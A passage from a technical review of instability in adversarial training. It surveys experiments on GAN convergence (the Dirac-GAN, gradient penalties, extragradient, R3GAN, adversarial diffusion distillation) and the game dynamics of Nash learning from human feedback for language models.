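In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of dataset to separate the effect of the loss from that of the training dynamics. They stabilized training with two penalties on the discriminator's gradients, then compared two losses. The generator covered 693 of the 1,000 modes with the classic loss and all 1,000 with a *relativistic* loss, which scores each generated image relative to a real one. With the classic loss, the generator can do well by moving all its samples just past a single boundary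 between real and fake, wherever on that boundary they land. The relativistic loss in effect keeps a boundary near every real image.

When Huang and colleagues penalized the gradients only on real images, both losses diverged early in training. There are proofs that training with this penalty converges if it starts close enough to equilibrium, but Huang and colleagues point out that networks are very unlikely to be that close early in training.

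### Vanishing gradients from a discriminator that is too good

In a GAN with the original loss, the discriminator that leader-follower theory favors, one close to its best response, can leave the generator with almost no gradient.

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) argues that the geometry of images can leave the generator without a useful gradient. Real photographs probably occupy only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. A generator's outputs do too, if its noise input has fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. Two such surfaces almost never line up, so some discriminator can separate them perfectly, and its output is flat around almost every real or generated image. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then at its maximum, $\log 2$, however close the surfaces are. For example, if every data point is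 0 and the generator always outputs $\theta$, the divergence is $\log 2$ whether $\theta$ is 10 or 0.1, and its gradient is zero at both values.

Arjovsky and Bottou trained a convolutional GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 steps. Even after 25 passes, when the generator's samples looked remarkably good, the new discriminator soon learned to tell them from real data. Over 4,000 discriminator steps, the gradient reaching the generator shrank by up to five orders of magnitude. Because the generator was frozen, the improving discriminator must have caused the drop.

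The modified generator loss, $-\log D$, avoids much of this problem. If the discriminator gives a sample a 0.1% chance of being real, the slope with respect to the discriminator's log-odds has size 0.001 for the original loss and 0.999 for the modified one. But the modified gradient is $-\nabla D/D$, and near a perfect discriminator both $\nabla D$ and $D$ are tiny, so small errors in either can change the ratio greatly. In the same frozen-generator test, Arjovsky and Bottou found that these gradients grew and became noisier as the discriminator improved, and that updating the generator with them made the samples noticeably worse.

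*Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, 2017) showed that the modified loss can still train a generator when the Jensen–Shannon divergence has no slope to follow. The data lay on a line in a higher-dimensional space, and the generator could produce only points on a line of its own. In one run, the two lines started out parallel, which made the divergence flat, but the generator still moved onto the data. In similar tests, gradients did not vanish with five discriminator updates per generator update, but 100 discriminator updates gave a worse fit than 1, 5 or 10.

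Vanishing gradients are thus mainly a problem with the original loss, and they appear when the discriminator is overtrained. The modified loss still works with a better discriminator, but not if the discriminator becomes too good.

### Discriminator overfitting

A discriminator can also separate real from generated images by memorizing the real ones. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) isolated this effect by training the same GAN on subsets of different sizes from a collection of 70,000 face photographs. Every run started the same way, but image quality eventually began to fall. The fewer photographs a run had, the earlier this happened.

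The discriminator classified its training images as real with increasing confidence, but it scored real photographs outside the training set more and more like fakes. Its feedback to the generator came to depend on only a few features, so the generator could produce nonsensical images without penalty. When Karras and colleagues randomly distorted every image before passing it to the discriminator, training converged with every dataset size they tested. They had not changed the loss or the networks, so the original failure came from too little data.

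Karras and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 benchmark is a limited-data problem. Some of the instability that researchers saw in GAN experiments on it may therefore have come from overfitting rather than from the two-player game.

### BigGAN's late collapse

Settings that are stable in small runs can fail in large ones. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, a scaled-up version of an earlier GAN for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Image quality improved greatly, but after hundreds of thousands of training steps it would fall from its peak to its lowest level within a few hundred steps.

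The table shows that collapse came earlier in larger runs. The Inception Score is higher when a pretrained classifier recognizes the generated images confidently and the images cover many categories. For runs that collapsed, the score comes from a checkpoint saved just before collapse.

| Setting | Images per batch | Step at which training collapsed | Inception Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier GAN | 256 | None in 1,000,000 | 52.5 |
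| Larger batches | 1,024 | None in 1,000,000 | 63.0 |
| Still larger batches | 2,048 | 732,000 | 76.9 |
| Layers 50% wider | 2,048 | about 295,000 | 93.0 |
| Full BigGAN | 2,048 | about 165,000 | 99.3 |
| Full BigGAN with the original width | 2,048 | about 371,000 | 86.9 |

Brock and colleagues found that the largest singular values of some of the generator's weight matrices grew steadily before a collapse and exploded when it happened. Capping these values stopped the growth but not the collapse, so the growth was at most part of the cause. Penalizing the discriminator's gradients prevented collapse, but it cut the Inception Score by 45% at the usual strength and by 20% at the weakest strength that still prevented sudden collapse. Randomly switching off some of the discriminator's units also stabilized training, but the best Inception Score was only 70.

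They also went back to checkpoints 10,000 or 20,000 steps before a collapse and resumed training with one change:

- Doubling both learning rates caused immediate collapse, although training is normally stable if it starts with those rates.
- Lowering only the discriminator's learning rate also caused immediate collapse.
- Lowering only the generator's learning rate delayed collapse, in some cases by more than 100,000 steps, but the images stopped improving or slowly got worse.
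- When the generator was frozen, the discriminator remained stable.
- When the discriminator was frozen, the generator collapsed at once, and the discriminator's loss rose above 300 from a normal range of 0 to 3.

The learning-rate results suggest that the discriminator has to keep up with the generator during training. Freezing the discriminator doesn't test these dynamics, because it turns training into ordinary minimization of one loss. The generator then exploits the fixed discriminator's errors.

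Overfitting may also have contributed to BigGAN's collapse. Its discriminators classified more than 98% of the training images correctly but only 50–55% of held-out ones, no better than guessing. On a dataset of 292 million images, roughly 200 times the size of ImageNet, training stayed stable for many hundreds of thousands of steps. Brock and colleagues conclude only that larger datasets may partly alleviate the problem. Their experiments do not show how much of the collapse came from the data and how much from the two-player dynamics, so BigGAN is weaker evidence about those dynamics than the experiment on the small ring of clusters.

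### Rotation and good generators away from equilibrium

The rotation in the $xy$ game also appears in GANs trained on images. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* measured this rotation on a mixture of two Gaussians, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, using both the modified GAN loss and a Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty.

One measurement followed a straight line from the initial parameters to a good later point and recorded the angle between this line and the players' joint gradient. If the players were only pulled toward that point, the gradient would lie along the line and reverse direction at the end. Rotation adds a sideways component that produces a characteristic bump in the angle curve, and this bump appeared for both losses on every dataset. The other measurement computed eigenvalues of the Jacobian $J$ and found large imaginary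 parts, which also indicate rotation. With the modified GAN loss, the eigenvalues clustered near the imaginary axis, where rotation is strong relative to the pull toward the point. With the Wasserstein loss, more of them indicated a clear pull toward the point.

The saddle points where these generators settled are not local Nash equilibria. On CIFAR-10 with the modified loss, the discriminator was at a saddle point too. The evidence for this is strong, because a single clearly negative eigenvalue in a player's own curvature rules out a minimum. The evidence that the points were stable is weaker. Stability requires every eigenvalue of $J$ to have a positive real part, but the researchers computed only the eigenvalues of largest magnitude. Some of even these had negative real parts, and the generators at those unstable points produced images about as good as those from the stable points.

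Fedus and colleagues describe GAN training as approaching a Nash equilibrium without necessarily reducing any divergence at each step. The eigenvalue measurements cast doubt on whether training reaches a Nash equilibrium, though they do not contradict the claim about divergences. In their synthetic experiments, Fedus and colleagues checked whether the generator matched a known distribution, but not whether either player could still gain by changing its parameters.

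Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019) argue in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs* that an unconstrained discriminator can always win by detecting errors too small for people to see, so the divergence at the discriminator's optimum cannot explain why GANs produce good images. They credit the simultaneous training of the two networks instead. If they are right, a GAN may work partly because its discriminator never reaches a best response.

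### What image quality can hide

In most of these experiments on real images, researchers judged the generator by its samples, either with a classifier or by eye. Good samples do not show that training converged. BigGAN's best images came from runs that were about to collapse, and they were generated using a moving average of the generator's weights, which need not match the parameters at any step of training. In the eigenvalue study, the researchers chose which points to analyze based on good performance, so the results may not apply to the last iterates of typical runs.

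A generator can score well without reproducing the data. When Brock and colleagues restricted the noise fed to a trained BigGAN, its Inception Score rose from about 99 to 206. But the images became much less varied, and the Fréchet Inception Distance worsened from 8.7 to 25.

Missing modes can be just as hard to notice by eye. Metz and colleagues saw no obvious difference in quality between CIFAR-10 images from ordinary and unrolled GANs. They then searched for the noise input that brought each generator's output closest to a given training image. They compared four GANs, an ordinary one and three with different amounts of unrolling. The GAN with 10 unrolled steps gave the closest match for 61% of the images, and the ordinary GAN did so for fewer than 1%.

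## Experiments on what stabilizes generative adversarial networks

The Dirac-GAN, which has one parameter per player, is about the smallest GAN that fails to converge. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) built it in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* to find out which popular fixes for unstable training work, and why.

### One parameter per network

Every data point is 0, and the generator always outputs the number $\theta$. The discriminator gives each point $x$ the score $\psi x$, where a higher score means "more likely fake". With the original GAN loss, the generator minimizes and the discriminator maximizes

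$$L(\theta,\psi)=-\ln\left(1+e^{-\theta\psi}\right)-\ln 2$$

At the only equilibrium, $\theta=\psi=0$. The generator matches the data, and the discriminator gives every point the same score.

If $\theta$ starts at 1, the discriminator raises $\psi$ to mark positive numbers as fake, which pushes $\theta$ down toward 0. The slope $\psi$ is steepest when $\theta$ reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. The discriminator starts to reverse the slope only after $\theta$ passes 0, and the same thing then happens from the other side.

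Near the equilibrium, this is the $xy$ game with half the coupling. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian $J$ are $\pm i/2$, which means rotation without any inward pull. A gradient penalty adds $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ to the discriminator's loss, so that steep slopes are costly. The eigenvalues become

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-\frac14}$$

Their real part is now positive, which creates a pull toward the equilibrium. (Mescheder and colleagues define the matrix with the opposite sign, so in their paper the real part becomes negative.) The table shows the effect with simultaneous steps of size 0.1.

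| Penalty strength $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues | Long-run change in distance from equilibrium per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $\pm0.5i$ | Grows by 0.12% |
| 0.1 | $0.05\pm0.50i$ | Shrinks by 0.38% |
| 1 | 0.5 (twice) | Shrinks by 5% |
| 10 | 0.025 and 9.97 | Shrinks by 0.25% |

At $\gamma=1$ the rotation disappears. A much stronger penalty slows training, because the slope stays so shallow that the generator barely moves.

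Image GANs can have the same problem. Photographs probably lie on a thin surface in the space of possible images, and nothing in the original loss makes the discriminator flat in the directions that lead off that surface. The discriminator can therefore push even a perfect generator away from the data. Nagarajan and Kolter proved in 2017 that GAN training without a penalty converges locally under certain conditions if the data and the generator's output fill the whole space. Their proof doesn't cover the Dirac-GAN, whose data is a single point.

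### Which remedies converge

In a full-sized GAN, the penalty applies to the discriminator's gradient with respect to its input. The $R_1$ penalty averages the squared gradient over real data, and $R_2$ averages it over generated data:

$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\|\nabla_xD(x)\|^2,\qquad R_2=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\|\nabla_xD(x)\|^2$$

In the Dirac-GAN, both gradient penalties equal $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$. *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains that the generator's updates depend on the discriminator's slope, so training can stop most easily at a perfect generator if the slope on real data is zero.

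The table lists the results for the Dirac-GAN. "Yes" means that training converges from nearby starting points if the steps are small enough.

| Remedy | What it changes | Does it converge? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modified generator loss | The generator maximizes its chance of passing as real | Only with infinitely small steps, and very slowly |
| Wasserstein loss with clipped weights | The discriminator's output is unbounded, but its slope has a cap | No |
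| Wasserstein loss with gradient penalty (WGAN-GP) | The discriminator pays for slopes that differ from 1 | No |
| DRAGAN | The original loss plus a similar penalty near the data | No |
| Instance noise | Real and generated samples both receive random noise | Yes |
| $R_1$ or $R_2$ | The discriminator pays for any slope | Yes |
| Consensus optimization | Both players pay for large loss gradients | Yes |

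The Wasserstein loss addresses vanishing gradients by measuring how far the generated samples would have to move to match the data. In the Dirac-GAN this distance is $|\theta|$, which, unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, shrinks as the generator approaches the data. But when $\theta$ crosses 0, the best discriminator jumps from one extreme slope to the other, and a discriminator trained for a fixed number of steps per generator update cannot adjust in time. WGAN-GP replaces the hard cap on the slope with a penalty that pushes the slope toward 1 or −1 even when the generator already matches the data.

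Training the discriminator more often does not help under the original loss. With five discriminator steps per generator step, the parameters still circle the equilibrium. Two-time-scale updates also fail because, unless $\theta$ is exactly 0, a steeper slope always improves the discriminator, so it has no best response. Instance noise stabilizes training, and noise with variance $\sigma^2$ produces the same eigenvalues as a gradient penalty with $\gamma=\sigma^2/2$.

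Mescheder and colleagues also proved that training with $R_1$ or $R_2$ converges locally for GANs in general, provided that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and the discriminator can detect any small deviation from them.

Mescheder and colleagues' image experiments partly agreed with their toy example, the Dirac-GAN. On CIFAR-10, training was unstable without a penalty and stable with $R_1$ or $R_2$. On ImageNet, a GAN without a penalty soon suffered mode collapse, while $R_1$ kept training stable. But WGAN-GP did well on CIFAR-10, even though it does not converge in the Dirac-GAN. They suggest that it may circle close enough to the equilibrium to produce good images, or that it settles at a kind of equilibrium the Dirac-GAN lacks. A more flexible discriminator can curve like a bowl around the data and hold the generator in place. If the Dirac-GAN's discriminator can also use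 a term in $x^2$, training can converge even without a penalty.

### Spectral normalization and weight averaging

Spectral normalization, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by its largest singular value. No layer can then increase the distance between two inputs, which keeps the slope of the whole network at or below about 1. This limits the size of the gradient that the generator receives from the discriminator, but it doesn't move the slope toward zero. BigGAN's training still collapsed with spectral normalization in both the generator and the discriminator.

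Weight averaging leaves the game alone and changes which generator the developer keeps. During training, the developer maintains a second copy of the weights and updates it by

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow\beta\bar\theta+(1-\beta)\theta$$

with $\beta$ typically 0.999 or higher. In the Dirac-GAN, alternating steps of size 0.1 take the players around the equilibrium about once every 126 steps. Once the average has forgotten its starting point, it moves in a circle only about 2% as wide. The averaged generator is then almost perfect, although training has made no progress toward the equilibrium.

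The example favors averaging, because the generator's output is its parameter, but averaging often works in deep networks too.

### Tuning budget and the choice of loss

In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven GAN losses on four image datasets. For each loss and dataset, they tried 100 random combinations of settings, such as learning rates and penalty strengths, then retrained the best combination 50 times. The table shows the average Fréchet Inception Distance for four of the losses; lower is better.

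| Loss | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Modified generator loss | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Wasserstein, clipped weights | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

The ranking depended on the dataset, with WGAN-GP the best of the seven losses on faces and the worst on digits. The tuning budget mattered more, since a loss with worse typical results could beat a better one if it got more tuning attempts. Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any loss consistently beat the modified generator loss, although the clipped Wasserstein loss had a better average on all four datasets. Its lead on digits was only 0.1.

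The study measured how good the images can get, not how reliably training converges. Lucic and colleagues used the best checkpoint from each run and excluded outliers, usually severe mode collapses or failed runs, from the averages. They used essentially one network design and did not test $R_1$ or $R_2$.

### Optimistic and extragradient methods on images

*Training GANs with Optimism* first tested the optimistic method on short DNA sequences drawn from a known distribution, which makes a generator's error directly measurable. When checkpoints were selected by held-out discriminator loss, Wasserstein GANs trained with the optimistic method matched the distribution better across 50 runs per setting than those trained with ordinary gradient steps, with or without momentum.

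The same paper introduced an optimistic version of Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. On CIFAR-10, optimistic Adam with one discriminator step per generator step achieved higher Inception Scores than ordinary Adam with one or five. All the methods used settings from earlier work on WGAN-GP, so part of the gap may be because those settings suited some methods better than others.

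*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) tuned each optimizer extensively. The table shows the best Inception Score on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. The last column uses a uniform average of the generator's weights over training.

| Optimizer | Clipped Wasserstein GAN | WGAN-GP | WGAN-GP, averaged weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
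| Adam, simultaneous steps | 6.05 | 7.51 | 7.68 |
| Adam, five discriminator steps per generator step | 5.45 | 7.57 | 8.01 |
| Optimistic Adam | 5.74 | 7.98 | 8.18 |
| Adam with extragradient | 6.38 | 7.90 | 8.47 |

Extragradient scored 0.33 higher than the better Adam baseline on both the clipped GAN and WGAN-GP. Optimistic Adam scored 0.41 higher than the baseline on WGAN-GP but 0.31 lower on the clipped GAN. Averaging the weights raised the score of ordinary Adam with five discriminator steps by 0.44, without any change to training. Combining averaging with extragradient gave the highest score. Every run had 500,000 generator updates, and extragradient computes two gradients per update, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

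Mertikopoulos, Zenati and colleagues (2018), in *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems*, tested an extra gradient step with Adam on CIFAR-10 and a set of celebrity faces. The extra step stabilized image quality, which otherwise tended to drop noticeably during training. Chavdarova, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient*, addressed the sampling noise that can make extragradient fail. On handwritten digits, their method performed about as well as one that used the whole dataset for every gradient, while needing less computation. It also made training more stable on other standard datasets.

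These experiments support the idea that rotation harms GAN training and that a trial step can reduce the harm. They do not test the convergence theorems, because Gidel and colleagues offer no proof for extragradient combined with Adam and the networks' losses are not convex. WGAN-GP is also not zero-sum, because its penalty depends on the generator's samples but appears only in the discriminator's loss.

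### Why penalties and averaging spread further

Averaging was easy to adopt because it needs only a second copy of the weights. An exact gradient penalty is computationally demanding because it requires differentiating through a gradient. Extragradient is demanding too, so the amount of computation does not explain why penalties became more common.

The Dirac-GAN suggests one reason. With steps of size 0.1, an extragradient step reduces the distance from equilibrium by about 0.12%, while a plain step with a penalty of $\gamma=1$ reduces it by 5%. Extragradient's inward pull is proportional to the square of the step size and the penalty's to the step size itself, so the penalty is much stronger at the small step sizes that training networks requires. When steps are small, the penalty's pull can also outweigh gradient noise, whereas extragradient's cannot if its trial and real steps are the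 same size.

Penalties also address failures not caused by rotation. An overfitted discriminator can have huge gradients on generated images, and extragradient would follow them with only a small correction. A penalty on generated images makes these gradients smaller.

Another weakness of the optimistic method in GANs is that it relies on the opponent's next move being predictable. *Training GANs with Optimism* notes that training the discriminator several times per generator step makes that move less predictable. In the DNA experiment, optimism worked better with one discriminator step than with five, which was the usual number for Wasserstein GANs.

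### R3GAN

In 2025, Huang and colleagues introduced R3GAN, which combines the $R_1$ and $R_2$ penalties with the relativistic loss. The penalties let it do without most of the tricks that had built up around GAN training. They proved that training with the relativistic loss does not always converge without a penalty, but converges locally with $R_1$ or $R_2$ under assumptions similar to those of Mescheder and colleagues.

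Local convergence was not enough to keep training stable in practice. When training with $R_1$ alone diverged on the 1,000 digit combinations, the discriminator's gradients on generated images, which $R_2$ penalizes, exploded. Varying the strength of the $R_1$ penalty between 0.1 and 100 did not help.

Huang and colleagues then rebuilt StyleGAN2, a widely used image generator, one step at a time and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance on face photographs:

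| Version | Distance |
| --- | --- |
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| StyleGAN2 without its special features and tricks | 12.46 |
| The same, with the R3GAN loss | 11.65 |
| The same, with modern network designs | 7.05 |

Most of the improvement came from upgrading the networks. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made these upgrades possible, but they made the changes in sequence, so the results do not show whether the modern networks needed the new loss. The stripped-down StyleGAN2 trained stably on faces with $R_1$ alone, so the need for $R_2$ depends on the task.

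With longer training and tuned settings, R3GAN reached a Fréchet inception distance (FID, where lower is better) of 2.75 on faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On small ImageNet pictures its FID was 2.09, slightly better than that of a leading diffusion model that runs its network 79 times per image. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on large text-to-image tasks.

### Adversarial losses in diffusion and flow models

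Diffusion and flow models generate an image from noise by running a network many times. Adversarial training now helps developers distill such a model into a "student" that needs only one or a few runs. The discriminator compares the student's output with real data or with samples from the original model, the "teacher". *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) describes a range of these methods for images and video.

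The discriminator is often tightly constrained. In *NitroFusion2* (2026), it is a frozen, pretrained diffusion model with small trainable parts attached. This resembles the tractable case in which a discriminator only learns weights on fixed features, although the trainable parts may be more complex. *StocBench* (2026), which covers models of random physical processes, adds an $R_1$ penalty and takes five discriminator steps per generator step to keep the discriminator ahead of the generator.

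Starting from a pretrained model also makes the generator's task easier. According to *Stable Audio 3* (2026), which trains an audio generator with a relativistic loss, this makes early training more stable. A pretrained generator may also start closer to equilibrium, as the local convergence theorems require, but its discriminator still has to approach it.

Many methods also keep a second loss that does not depend on the discriminator. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) keeps the ordinary diffusion or flow loss and adds the adversarial loss only at lower noise levels. It compares each model with a control that has the same starting checkpoint, data and training length but no adversarial loss, so any difference in image quality comes from that loss.

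Stability remains a concern. *ROAD* (2026) reports that purely adversarial distillation of text-to-image models has struggled with stability and with following prompts, so most developers use the adversarial loss only to support another one. To address this, it redesigns the discriminator and uses a version of $R_1$ that applies to each output separately instead of to their average. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) trains flow models with a relativistic loss, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and approximates the penalties in a way that takes less computation. Its follow-up, *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026), says that those models still suffer from vanishing gradients and need penalties, distorted inputs and occasional resets of the discriminator. *Efficient Diffusion Distillation via Embedding Loss* (2026) lists a possibly unstable equilibrium among the drawbacks of adversarial losses and estimates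 that they increase computation 1.5- to 2-fold. Emphasizing these problems helps make the case for the alternatives or improvements that all these papers propose.

### How damping can move the equilibrium

Most of the successful methods add damping or restrict one player, which changes the game. The gradient penalties $R_1$ and $R_2$ preserve the equilibrium if the generator can match the data exactly, because the discriminator should then be flat around the data even without a penalty. Otherwise, the penalized game may have a different equilibrium.

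A distillation loss can also move the equilibrium. Suppose the Dirac-GAN's generator learns from a teacher that always outputs 0.1 instead of 0, through an added loss of $\tfrac{c}{2}(\theta-0.1)^2$. This term damps the rotation, much as a penalty on the discriminator does. On its own, it leaves the generator's equilibrium at 0, because the discriminator's slope can cancel the effect of the teacher's error. But if the discriminator also has a gradient penalty with weight $\gamma$, and $c=\gamma=1$, the equilibrium moves to about $\theta=0.08$. Training then converges quickly, but the generator reproduces 80% of the teacher's error. Weakening either term moves the equilibrium back toward 0 but also reduces the damping.

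## Experiments with language models trained to win pairwise preferences

A language model can train against a copy of itself, with each copy trying to write the response that people prefer. This setup grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to score responses from those comparisons, and the language model trains to earn high scores. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one response $y$ to another response $y'$:

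$$P(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

### Preferences that run in a circle

If answer A scores higher than answer B, and B scores higher than answer C, then A must score higher than C. But a group's preferences can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

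*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which answer $b$ beats $a$ 90% of the time, $c$ beats $b$ 90% of the time, and $a$ beats $c$ 80% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of all three comparisons gives $c$ the highest score and predicts that $c$ beats $a$ about 57% of the time, although the true figure is 20%. A language model that maximizes this score always answers $c$, so it loses to $a$ 80% of the time.

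In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed learning a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer. Such a model can represent cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one design, which maps each response to a vector and compares two vectors with a formula that changes sign when their order is swapped. For example, three vectors spaced evenly around a circle can each beat the next one clockwise.

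The preference model then defines a game between two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$. The first receives its average win rate minus one half, $P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tfrac12$, and the second receives the negative, so the game is zero-sum. The game is also symmetric, so both players can use the same policy at equilibrium. That policy wins at least 50% of the time against any opponent. In the three-answer example, it gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11.

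Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also reflects a divided population better. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size disagree about three answers, and a slight change in the groups' sizes can change which answer scores highest. RLHF would then switch from always giving one answer to always giving another, whereas the equilibrium stays close to an even mix.

### Plain self-play on three answers

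Two identical policies that make the same update remain identical, so a single policy can play both sides. The simplest method is multiplicative weights:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}$$

Suppose the policy starts with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for $a$, $b$ and $c$. Against this mix, $a$ wins 39% of the time, $b$ 46% and $c$ 64%, so the policy shifts toward $c$. Once $c$ is common, $a$ wins most often, so the policy shifts toward $a$, then toward $b$, and then back toward $c$.

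The policy also drifts outward, as it does in matching pennies. With $\eta=0.3$, a loop near the equilibrium takes about 100 updates and ends about 22% farther from the equilibrium than it began. Eventually, the policy gives almost only one answer for long stretches. Exploitability is then close to 0.6 when that answer is $c$ and 0.8 when it is $a$ or $b$, compared with 0.28 at the start.

### Update rules and their guarantees

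Swamy and colleagues introduced SPO in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). It samples several responses from one policy and rewards each according to the share of the others it beats. Yue Wu and colleagues introduced SPPO the same year, which uses regression to approximate the multiplicative-weights update. The convergence proofs for both methods cover only the average of the policies produced during training.

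Most of the other methods add a KL penalty of strength $\alpha$ for leaving a reference policy $\rho$, usually the model before preference training. They first mix the current policy with the reference:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha\eta}\,\rho(y)^{\alpha\eta}$$

INPO, from Yuheng Zhang and colleagues, multiplies these probabilities by $e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}$, so the policy trains against its current self while being pulled back toward the reference. Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD uses $e^{\eta P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)}$ instead, so the policy trains against the mixture. They proved that if the step size shrinks suitably, the last iterate after $T$ updates is within a KL divergence of $8/(\alpha^2(T+1))$ of the regularized equilibrium. With $\alpha=0.1$, the bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 after about 80,000 updates.

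In the three-answer example, with $\alpha=0.1$ and the starting policy as the reference, the penalty moves the equilibrium to probabilities of about 0.27, 0.28 and 0.45. Against this equilibrium policy, $b$ wins less than half the time but $c$ wins about 53% of the time, so exploitability is about 0.06. A policy that has converged to this equilibrium therefore no longer guarantees a 50% win rate against every opponent.

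The table compares what the proofs guarantee for the last iterate.

| Method | Regularized equilibrium | Original equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPO and SPPO | No guarantee | Only the average policy converges |
| Nash-MD | Error proportional to $1/T$ | No guarantee |
| INPO | Converges | No guarantee |
| Magnetic preference optimization (MPO) | Geometric | Converges if every stage is solved exactly |
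| COMAL | Geometric within a stage | Converges, with no rate |
| Extragradient preference optimization (EGPO) | Geometric | Comes within a chosen error with a weak enough penalty |
| Nash mirror prox | Geometric | No guarantee |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Not applicable | Geometric after an initial period |

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) applies magnetic mirror descent to language models and reaches the equilibrium of the original game by moving the reference policy in stages. COMAL also moves the reference policy, but Liu and colleagues proved that approximate solutions are enough if each stage makes sufficient progress. Their theorem assumes that some equilibrium uses every response the initial policy can produce. A language model gives even gibberish a tiny positive probability, so the assumption fails if any such response loses to all the others, because that response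 cannot be part of an equilibrium.

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) apply extragradient to the regularized game in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*. With noisy win-rate estimates, the error still shrinks geometrically, but only to a floor that depends on the noise. Their theorem limits the step size to about $1/(2N)$, where $N$ is the number of possible responses. With a million responses, coming within 0.1 of the original equilibrium takes about 20 million updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exact method also samples responses uniformly, which would mostly produce nonsense, so in practice Zhou and colleagues sample from the current model with extra randomness.

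In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved that optimistic multiplicative weights converges geometrically to the original equilibrium without a penalty, if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. The guaranteed rate is proportional to the cube of the smallest probability in that equilibrium, a cube that is at most one in a billion when there are 1,000 responses.

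In their simulations with 10 responses, the method converged geometrically in every game, while the regularized methods stopped at an error set by their penalty. SPPO, MPO and another optimistic method, ONPO, did not converge even after extensive tuning. All three require solving a smaller optimization problem at every update, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the 10 gradient steps they allowed for it were too few. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang et al.) reports a geometric last-iterate rate for ONPO, but Zhou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues list only convergence of the average for it in their comparison tables.

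Convergence can also be easier when preferences are closer to being described by a single score. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves last-iterate convergence of mirror descent to the regularized equilibrium, at a rate that depends on how close the preferences are to additive. If they are close enough to additive, convergence is geometric even with no penalty on the size of each update.

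### From probabilities to network weights

Most of these proofs assume the method can set the probability of each response separately and directly. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) first made the same assumption for Nash mirror prox, in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*. Their later revision of the paper, *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, studies gradient steps on a policy's parameters.

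The revised paper proves that self-play policy gradients converge to the regularized equilibrium if the penalty is strong enough. The proof also assumes an approximate Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition and, when gradients are noisy, batches that keep growing. The required penalty can be far stronger than those used in practice. For three answers and a uniform reference policy, the constants derived for softmax policies imply a penalty $\alpha$ of roughly 13, while the language-model runs of Tiapkin and colleagues used penalties between 0.001 and 0.1. They leave open whether the condition is necessary or results from the method of proof.

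To avoid the condition, they add a second penalty, for moving away from a recent policy. Their practical version, Nash Prox, uses a moving average of the network's weights as that policy.

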